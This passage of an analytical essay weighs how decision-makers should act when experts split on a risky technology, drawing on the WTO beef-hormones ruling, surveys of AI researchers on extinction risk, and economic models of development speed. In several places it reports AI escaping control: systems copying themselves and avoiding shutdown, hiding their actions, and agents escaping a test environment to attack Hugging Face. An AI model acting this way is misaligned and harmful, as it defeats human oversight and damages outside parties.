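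Europe lost anyway, because its experts were not evenly split on whether hormone residues in meat cause cancer. Most of the studies it cited had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. IARC had examined whether such hormones could cause cancer in general, but not whether the residues in meat did. One scientist, George Lucier, estimated that of every million women, 110,000 would get breast cancer and one of those cases would come from eating treated meat. He had not studied the residues himself, and the Appellate Body did not think his opinion could outweigh the studies that had. Europe also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones, which the judges accepted as a legitimate concern, but they found that Europe had never properly assessed it.

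Under this ruling, the government in the running example could hold back if the five pessimists had examined the technology itself and published their reasons. One such pessimist out of ten would probably be enough. Five famous scientists with only general worries about the technology would not be enough. The ruling allows a government to hold back but does not require it to, so another government could proceed on the same ten opinions.

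Environmental law puts more pressure on governments to act. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A minister therefore cannot justify delay just by pointing to the optimistic half of her experts. She can still argue that the damage would be minor, or that the measure costs too much for what it achieves. The principle does not specify who bears the burden of proof.

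Under the European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, officials may take precautions when scientists have identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. The measures should be proportionate, consistent with those taken in similar cases, and open to review, and should take account of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. Officials should also consider the views of a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible and reputable. Companies already bear the burden of proving safety for products that need approval before sale, such as drugs and pesticides. For other products, authorities may shift that burden to the producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule. So even in a jurisdiction known for precaution, an even split among experts can lead to opposite results, depending on whether legislators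 had required approval for that type of product before the experts disagreed.

### Mistakes that leave no record

Researchers can rarely tell whether an agency was right to follow its default, though they can count how often it did. The FDA receives reports of injuries from drugs it approves, but nobody can identify the patients whom a rejected drug would have saved. Similarly, the eventual approval of the six drugs that lost a first vote and won a second does not show whether the extra evidence justified the delay.

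Europe banned hormone-treated meat, while America allowed it. By Lucier's estimate, the meat would have caused roughly 190 breast cancers among Europe's 190 million or so women, in addition to the 20 million or so cases they would have had anyway. Breast cancer rates in America and Europe differ by far more than that for other reasons, so comparing them could not show whether the ban had prevented those 190 cases or none.

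## How far AI experts are really split

Surveys of AI experts show a wide spread of opinion about the technology's danger, rather than two camps of about equal size. The share who appear alarmed ranges from 3% to 77%, depending on the question. The idea that experts are evenly split comes from these surveys. AI has no advisory committee whose members vote on whether the technology is too dangerous to develop.

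### Calling the risk overstated

The result closest to an even split comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, in which Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements. Forty-three percent agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated." The average answer was 3.13 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), barely above the neutral 3.

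Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. Those answers can be consistent, because calling a risk overstated means comparing it with what other people say about it. Field cites one safety researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. An expert who thinks the chance is 10% can find that overstated and still want to hold back when L is 19. A decision-maker therefore can't assume that the 43% consider AI safe.

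Field describes two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

These clusters are correlations between answers, which would also appear if experts were spread along a continuous scale from relaxed to worried. When respondents rated on a five-point scale whether the risks are overstated, the standard deviation was 1.19. It would have been 2 if half had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and 1.41 if the answers had been spread evenly over the five options. Two moderate camps, one answering 2 and the other 4, could produce a standard deviation near 1.19,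 but two camps at the ends of the scale could not.

The sample is also small. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points around the 43% figure. The breakdown by profession rests on even fewer people, since the published shares are consistent with 86 respondents and the safety researchers' averages with a group of only seven.

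### Why the disagreement persists

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more thorough attempt to find out what divides the experts. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. All the concerned participants were specialists, while the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

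The organisers made the groups equal and chose people who disagreed strongly, so the 11–11 split is not evidence of how opinion divides elsewhere. Counting only specialists would make the split 11–2, but that is no better evidence, because the concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

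At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Writers who quote 25% and 0.1%, as Lohn does to illustrate Belief and Plausibility, are using the starting figures. The running example uses 0.1% and 20%, which are close to the final figures.

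Even that small change had little to do with persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement.

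The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Evidence of these abilities would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while a negative finding would reassure the concerned group.

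Most of the disagreement was about what happens later. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work (median probabilities of 90% and 88%). They differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant way, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

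These estimates rested on different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned that a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones when it arrived, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

The groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. Both figures exceed the threshold if L is above about 2.3. The sceptics spread the risk over the whole period, while the concerned group placed most of it before 2100.

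Some sceptics also found their own low estimates alarming. One said that policymakers should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance. For this person L is above 99, so both camps' probabilities lead to the same verdict.

Another explanation, from Field, is that many sceptics do not know the arguments. Of the respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising systems more capable than humans, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

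I doubt that unfamiliarity explains much. Someone who is already worried about AI has more reason to learn this vocabulary. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was also only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field also randomly assigned participants one of four articles to read, and any change in their opinions was too small to distinguish from chance. With 87 people left by that stage, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But the institute's sceptics spent far longer on the arguments and hardly changed their minds.

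### Where the line falls

The largest recent survey to ask for probabilities comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18%.

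About 51% of the researchers gave a figure of at least 10%. This near-even split shows only that 10% is close to their median estimate, since any group divides roughly in half at its own median. To turn the estimates into verdicts, a decision-maker has to compare them with her threshold. When L is 9, the threshold is 10% and the verdicts are almost tied. When L is 3, the threshold is 25%, and only 26% of the researchers are at or above it, so the same estimates favor proceeding by about three to one.

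The estimates also differ from those in the running example, where nobody gives a figure between 0.1% and 20%. About a quarter of the researchers gave at least 10% but less than 25%. The median has doubled since 2023, but this may exaggerate the change because people favour round numbers. If a few more researchers had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would not have moved.

The survey's most even split was over which global rate of AI development would make researchers most optimistic about the next five years: 34% chose a faster rate, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. These preferences reflect more than views about danger. If similar groups answered the questions about pace and disaster, at least 14% of the researchers put the chance of disaster at 10% or higher and still preferred the current pace or a faster one. They may think that going slower has dangers too, or that the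 benefits are worth the risk.

A tally of experts also doesn't show how unsure each one is. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

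The panel's 2026 results also suggest that if experts and superforecasters still disagree about catastrophe, it is probably not mainly because superforecasters expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, if artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

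### What the question asks about

Surveys often define catastrophe differently. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. If billions of people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control of their future to machines, that could count as a disaster in the AI Impacts survey but not in theirs.

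Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in spring 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a different event, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used a similar measure, the median estimate by 2100 was 12% for AI specialists and 2.13% for superforecasters, a ratio of less than six. The final estimates of the hand-picked groups in the 2023 project differed by a factor of about 170, though for a narrower event.

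Most experts expect AI to cause harm soon if the threshold for harm is low enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cause a loss that large.

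Wording greatly affects experts' answers, even to questions about dates. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, researchers put the 50% date at 2098.

The most widely repeated evidence against a split is the finding that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. It comes from a survey of 4,260 researchers, conducted in June and July 2024 and reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Respondents were asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and not to estimate a probability. The journal *Nature* reported the result in April 2026, and Intelligibberish turned it into a much stronger headline, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the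 Apocalypse* (2026).

Each respondent could name only one top worry, and no worry dominated. The most common, malicious use, accounted for 10.6% of the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues put 3.4% of the answers under existential risk, 4.0% under alignment and control, and 1.0% under disempowerment. Together these categories cover at most 8.4% of the answers.

A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about fake videos that are already circulating. This fits the AI Impacts survey, in which 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The two surveys therefore rank the worries similarly, although people have used them to support opposite conclusions about extinction.

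| What the survey counted | Share of respondents | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Field |
| Give at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 51% | AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio |
| Would be most optimistic with slower development | 34% | AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio |
| Give at least a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 26% | AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio |
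| Think AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Name existential risk as their greatest worry | 3% | O’Donovan and colleagues |

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise surveys that ask researchers for probabilities, because such surveys treat researchers as able to predict the future and hide how uncertain they are. This criticism is reasonable when applied to a single number, but a decision-maker who has to compare a risk with a threshold needs an estimate of how likely the harm is, which a list of concerns does not give.

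### Who counts and who replies

AI safety specialists agree less than other AI researchers that catastrophic risks are overstated. On Field's five-point scale, their average agreement was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Academics made up about two-thirds of the sample. If the three groups had equal weight, the average would fall to 2.80, and the experts as a whole would lean towards disagreeing instead of agreeing.

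There are arguments for favouring either kind of expert. Safety researchers know more about the proposed ways AI might escape control, but they probably chose the field because they were already worried. Other researchers have less reason to have studied those scenarios. Field found that they knew slightly more about the technical side of machine learning, but that doesn't necessarily help anyone predict the behaviour of much more advanced systems.

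People's concerns about AI vary with their position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that when its journalists privately asked AI leaders what risk worried them most, almost all named a deadly engineered pathogen. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 72% of the national security practitioners surveyed put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats. Both groups worried mainly about what people might do with AI, as did many of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues.

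The large surveys also provide little information about researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. AI Impacts recruits people through their publications, and Portfolio notes that the leading companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws from.

Interviews with company insiders cannot fill that gap. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes a series of interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. The organisation behind the series says its sample is unrepresentative because it found people through its own contacts, and those with something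 to say were more likely to agree to take part.

In each large survey, most of the people invited did not answer. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and had a response rate of 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire; only 5.3% of those invited finished it. If 51% of the people who answered AI Impacts gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, and 40% of those who didn't answer would have done the same, the share of everyone invited who hold that view is 41%. If 60% of those who didn't answer would have, it is 59%.

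Katja Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts surveys, defends their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and says misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust they are. Most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but worried academics could still be more likely to reply than unworried ones.

The surveys therefore can't establish that experts are evenly split, and the better ones suggest that they aren't. Researchers' estimates range widely, with a median of about 10%, and a large majority think the risk deserves attention, though few consider it their chief concern. The surveys also haven't shown that the more and less worried experts are equally credible. The experts' forecasting records don't settle this, and members of each group may not have reached their views independently. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of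 the most informative questions for either group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

### Opinion after the summer of 2026

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large international group of experts agrees that today's AI systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. To cause a loss of control, future systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting attempts to shut them down. The experts disagree about how likely such improvements are to lead to that outcome.

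The report came out before the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, then said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

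Others remained unconvinced. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that predictions of extinction are not specific enough to be disproved. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, argues that making a virus takes far more than designing one, because a single misplaced step ruins the process. His argument addresses only one route to catastrophe. Statements like these show that experts still held both views after the summer, but not how many had changed their minds.

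The publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, while 29% expected it to be bad. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development.

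These figures are hard to compare with earlier ones because the questions and samples were different, and with 103 people the margin of error on a figure of 40% is more than nine percentage points. In 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower development and 9% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Opinion had also been shifting before the summer, since AI Impacts' median rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024.

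So there is no good measurement yet of how much the incidents changed expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute is in a better position to provide one. It asked its panel about an AI-caused catastrophe in late spring, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The attack on Hugging Face came only weeks later, so if the institute asks the same people the same question again, it can compare their answers from before and after.

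## Economic models of how fast to develop a disputed technology

If better evidence about a technology is coming, a decision-maker can wait for it, start small and expand, or go ahead while others do the research. In economists' models of this choice, the best option often depends mainly on a disputed number other than the probability of disaster.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected value from learning something before deciding. Suppose the decision-maker in the running example gives each camp a 50% chance of being right and can order a test that reveals which one is. For the nuclear reactor, the test might be an inspection that shows whether the control rods share a flaw in the metal.

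When L = 19, she holds back without the test and gets 0. With the test, she proceeds only if the optimists are right, which has a probability of one half and an expected gain of 0.98, so the test is worth 0.49. When L = 5, she would proceed without the test, so it helps only by stopping her if the pessimists are right. It is then worth only 0.10, the same as the year of research in the earlier example. As long as the two camps' figures lead to different decisions, the test is worth half the gain the optimists expect or half the loss the pessimists expect, whichever is smaller.

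| Loss L | Best act without the test | Expected value without it | Expected value with it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Proceed | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0 |
| 5 | Proceed | 0.397 | 0.497 | 0.10 |
| 19 | Hold back | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 500 | Hold back | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,999 | Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top and bottom rows, the same act is best on either camp's figures, so she should not pay for the research.

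Few tests are perfect. If the test identifies the right camp 80% of the time, its value at L = 19 falls from 0.49 to 0.09. At L = 5 it has no value, because she would proceed even after a result that favoured the pessimists. To be useful, a test has to be right more than 75% of the time at L = 19 and more than 83% of the time at L = 5.

Waiting for a test result also reduces the technology's value. Suppose the technology loses 5% of its remaining value with each year of delay. If the feared loss L is 5, the decision-maker should wait up to four years for a perfect test, but not five, because going ahead at once is worth 0.397, which is more than she would get by waiting that long. If L is 19, she would never proceed without the test, so she loses nothing by waiting, and even a test that takes ten years is worth about 0.29. Delay is therefore a stronger objection to research when the feared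 loss is small enough that she would have gone ahead anyway.

Sometimes the only way to learn which camp is right is to use the technology. Suppose there are ten similar regions, and launching in one brings a tenth of the benefit, risks a tenth of the loss and shows which camp is right. At L = 19, the first launch has an expected value of −0.10. But the option to launch in the other nine regions if the optimists prove right adds 0.44 in expected value, for a total of 0.34. The first launch is therefore worth making for the information it provides, even though it has a negative expected value by itself.

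As with partial deployment, this works only if the damage stays local. If one region's accident could harm all ten, the first launch has an expected value of about −1.8, and later launches could add at most 0.45.

### A speed limit for the developer

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two ways of learning. A developer learns by doing, as she scales the technology up, and by waiting. Learning by doing is risky because she cannot scale back down, while waiting postpones the benefits.

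The technology is either good or bad, and the larger its scale, the more society gains or loses. The developer cares about the same outcomes, but she may bear only part of the harm or capture an outsized share of the gains, so she tends to want more scale than society does. She may also know things the regulator does not. The regulator can tax or cap the technology at each date, and wants the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer may be learning and however lopsided her interests. This applies maxmin reasoning to the developer's information and interests instead of to the experts' assessments.

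The best policy is an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator caps the scale at the level she would choose herself, given the evidence so far. The developer can choose any scale up to the cap and pays nothing. The cap rises when the evidence is reassuring and otherwise stays the same.

The proof has two parts. First, no policy can guarantee a better result than having the regulator pick the scale herself, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator does not. Second, the speed limit never does worse than the regulator's pick. If the developer goes up to the limit, the result is exactly what the regulator would have picked. If the developer stops short of it, she must have a reason to prefer a smaller scale, and because she is keener on scale than society is, society would prefer the smaller scale for the same reason.

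In the running example with L = 19, society expects to gain 0.98 if the optimists are right and lose 3 if the pessimists are. Suppose the developer feels only a quarter of that loss, or 0.75. Society should hold back once the pessimists' chance of being right exceeds 25%, but the developer holds back only once it exceeds 57%. So whenever the developer stops voluntarily, society also wants her to stop. The cap is needed between 25% and 57%, where she would continue against society's interest.

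She may also launch less than the cap allows, because bad news could arrive later and she could not undo a larger launch. The option to wait is worth even more to society, since society bears more of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, for a technology with a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both provides this guarantee and never leaves the regulator with a reason to abandon it later. This matters when the capped technology is profitable, because a developer who expects the regulator to abandon the cap has a reason to act in ways that make that happen.

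The model assumes that the regulator and the developer start with the same probability that the technology is bad (a common prior), and that their estimates differ later only because the developer may learn more. It therefore does not directly represent two camps of experts. A regulator with a split panel must decide how much weight to give each camp before she can calculate the first cap. Although the policy protects her against a developer who knows more than she does, it does not protect her if she starts from the wrong prior.

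In some cases the prior matters little. In the ten-region example with L = 19, suppose that waiting for the first region's result destroys 5% of the value of launching in the other nine. Launching in one region first is then the best plan for any weight on the pessimists between about 2% and 75%. Within that range, the regulator doesn't need to decide which camp is more credible. She does need to know how much a small launch would reveal and whether the damage would stay local, and experts may be just as divided on those questions.

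Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the cap for AI should be. In June 2026, they thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month. An adaptive cap is meant to respond to such news, but a regulator cannot use the theorem to work out how much to adjust after one incident.

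### Quotas, and learning that needs no launch

In an earlier model by the same economists, the regulator limits how far a developer may go but sets no separate limit on how fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider only learning by doing. The regulator gets the best guarantee by charging a fixed fee for taking part, not taxing each step of development, and setting a hard quota. They compare this to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out a new product within set limits without all the usual rules. If the regulator learns too, she should adjust the quota as her beliefs change. She charges the fee because she counts the revenue as a benefit, whereas the regulator in the 2026 model counts only the technology's effects.

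The quota guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a developer makes one launch after another, and each has a separate chance of disaster, 0.1% if the optimists are right and 20% if the pessimists are. After four launches without a disaster, the pessimists' chance of being right has fallen from 50% to 29%. The next launch, taken by itself, is still not worth the risk to society, because 29% is above society's limit of 25%, but it is well below the developer's limit of 57%. Every uneventful launch encourages her to make another. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a tax that rises steadily with development can fail here, with no bound on how badly, whereas a hard quota stops the launches whatever the developer believes.

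In a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns only by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe the evidence in this model as public and arriving at the same rate whatever the regulator and the developer do. Holding back therefore sacrifices some benefits but no knowledge, which favours patience. If people instead learn only by using the technology, a complete ban leaves the experts as divided as before.

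Experts using this group of models disagree about how quickly evidence arrives with and without deployment. Two experts who agree on a 10% chance of disaster could still recommend opposite policies if one thinks laboratory research will settle the question and the other thinks only deployment can.

### Growth against extinction

All these models take the size of the loss, L, as given. Economists have used growth models to try to calculate L for the extreme case in which the gain is much faster growth and the loss is human extinction.

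Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare two futures. In one, people do without transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the main decisions. It either kills everyone at once or makes consumption grow much faster, by 30% a year in their main case. If W₀ is total welfare without the technology and W₁ is total welfare with a safe version of it, the highest tolerable chance of extinction is

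1 − W₀/W₁.

This is the threshold probability again, with L equal to W₀/(W₁ − W₀).

The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which economists write as θ and which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so there is no limit to what growth can add. When θ is above 1, there is a limit, and people already close to it have little to gain from any amount of growth. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, Growiec and Prettner find a tolerable risk of 45% at θ = 1, 0.28% at θ = 1.5 and 0.0012% at θ = 2. They regard values above 1 as the realistic ones.

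These thresholds could make the experts' disagreement irrelevant. If one camp puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the other at 20%, going ahead is better under both estimates at θ = 1, and holding back is better under both at θ = 2. Which camp is right matters only at the middle value of θ. Toxicologists and computer scientists have no special knowledge of θ.

The growth rate matters much less. At θ = 1.5, cutting it from 30% to 5% a year lowers the tolerable risk only from 0.28% to 0.11%.

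Another number matters nearly as much as θ and gets less attention. Welfare is zero at subsistence and zero after extinction, so the results depend on how far above subsistence people live now. The published figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar. Such people have almost nothing left to gain. If the ratio is 47 instead, which corresponds to subsistence at $1,000, the same formula gives very different thresholds:

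| Risk aversion θ | Tolerable risk, as published | Tolerable risk if consumption is 47 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 1.2% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it were almost completely safe. That conclusion is less secure than their range of growth rates and discount rates suggests. With the lower ratio and θ = 1.5, the threshold is 9.1%. For the running example, linear pooling gives 10.05%, just above the threshold, while logarithmic pooling gives 1.56%, far below it.

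Their case for spending on safety is stronger, because it holds even at θ = 1, the value that favours the gamble. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year. To remove two much smaller risks, a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner would still give up about 25%.

One paper compares having the technology with not having it, and says that its framework cannot find the best rate of growth. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue with rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. He treats the risk as known and finds that using a dangerous technology for a limited time can then be the best choice. Notes on a lecture by Jones (Markus' Academy, 2023) report that the first of his two models uses logarithmic utility (θ = 1) to make the trade-off clear.

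A simple example of this kind shows how sensitive the answer is. Suppose that running AI for T years raises consumption at a rate g and carries an annual extinction risk δ. After that, people stop and live on at the level they have reached. With logarithmic utility, the planner chooses T to make

e^(−δT) × (v + gT)

as large as possible. The first factor is the chance of surviving T years, and v is the value of a year of life today, measured in years of consumption. The best choice is T = 1/δ − v/g.

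If growth is 10% a year and v is 6, an annual risk of 1% gives T = 40. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for consumption 55 times as high. At an annual risk of 2%, T is negative, so the planner never starts. Two experts whose estimates differ only by a factor of two would therefore disagree over whether to have forty years of AI or none. But if θ is 2, a planner who accepts the 1% estimate stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 96% chance of survival. The disputed numbers here are the annual risk and, again, the value of getting richer.

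Jones also considers that AI may cure diseases, since extra years of life do not lose their value in the way that extra consumption does. If a technology would double everyone's remaining years, a planner who cared only about people alive today, and valued all those years equally, would accept almost a 50% chance of extinction whatever the value of θ. A planner who also counted future generations would accept far less. Growiec and Prettner reply that the other dangers AI might remove, such as asteroids and pandemics, are several orders of magnitude less likely to end humanity than misaligned AI. They thus answer the claim that AI would prevent extinction from other causes, but they do not address ordinary deaths from cancer or old age.

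### Risk ceilings and deadlines

Growth models of this kind treat the risk as fixed, but researchers can use extra time to reduce it. How much time they need depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026) asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive that research is.

The regulator wants to promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling limits the monthly hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe would arrive given that none has happened yet. The deadline ensures that no stage of development comes more than a year late, so that a rival cannot overtake. The lab divides a growing supply of computing power among its customers, research on more capable models, and safety research.

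Most of the key inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. In the model, moving at full speed from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.049 a month for three companies together, which is roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe in any month.

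A short calculation shows when the two promises conflict:

- Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times.
- If safety research is as productive as the Project's figures imply, and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months. The lab then needs at least 17.2 months.
- The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12.

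If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. Slowing down or reordering the work does not help, because there is too little time to learn what the final model requires.

Gan also describes a plan that works when productivity is a little higher. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of that power instead of half, and put the rest into safety.

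| Lowest productivity that the regulator cannot rule out | Can she keep both promises? | Five-year value of services that customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of the assumed level | No | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with a shorter learning phase | 4.1% |

At 69%, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers would get nothing for the first two and a half years, though the loss looks modest, at 13%, when spread over five. It is hard to imagine a company or a government keeping to such a plan. The limit itself is weaker protection than it seems, since staying exactly at it for 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. The plan does much better only because it stays well below the limit most of the time.

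Going slower can increase the risk of catastrophe in this economic model. Each advance to a stronger AI system carries a risk that slowing down does not change, and operating a dangerous system adds more risk every month. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 7.7% raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every stage. Under the same assumption, a one-year pause at the very beginning lowers the chance by 4.7 points. The early system is not very dangerous, and the lab has more computing power when it resumes, so it gets through the dangerous later stages faster. This result assumes that rushing through those stages creates no extra danger.

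Another reason early pauses are usually best is that what researchers learn makes every later model safer. Waiting can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons go out of date. When Gan assumes that productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a one-year pause moves from the beginning to the tenth month.

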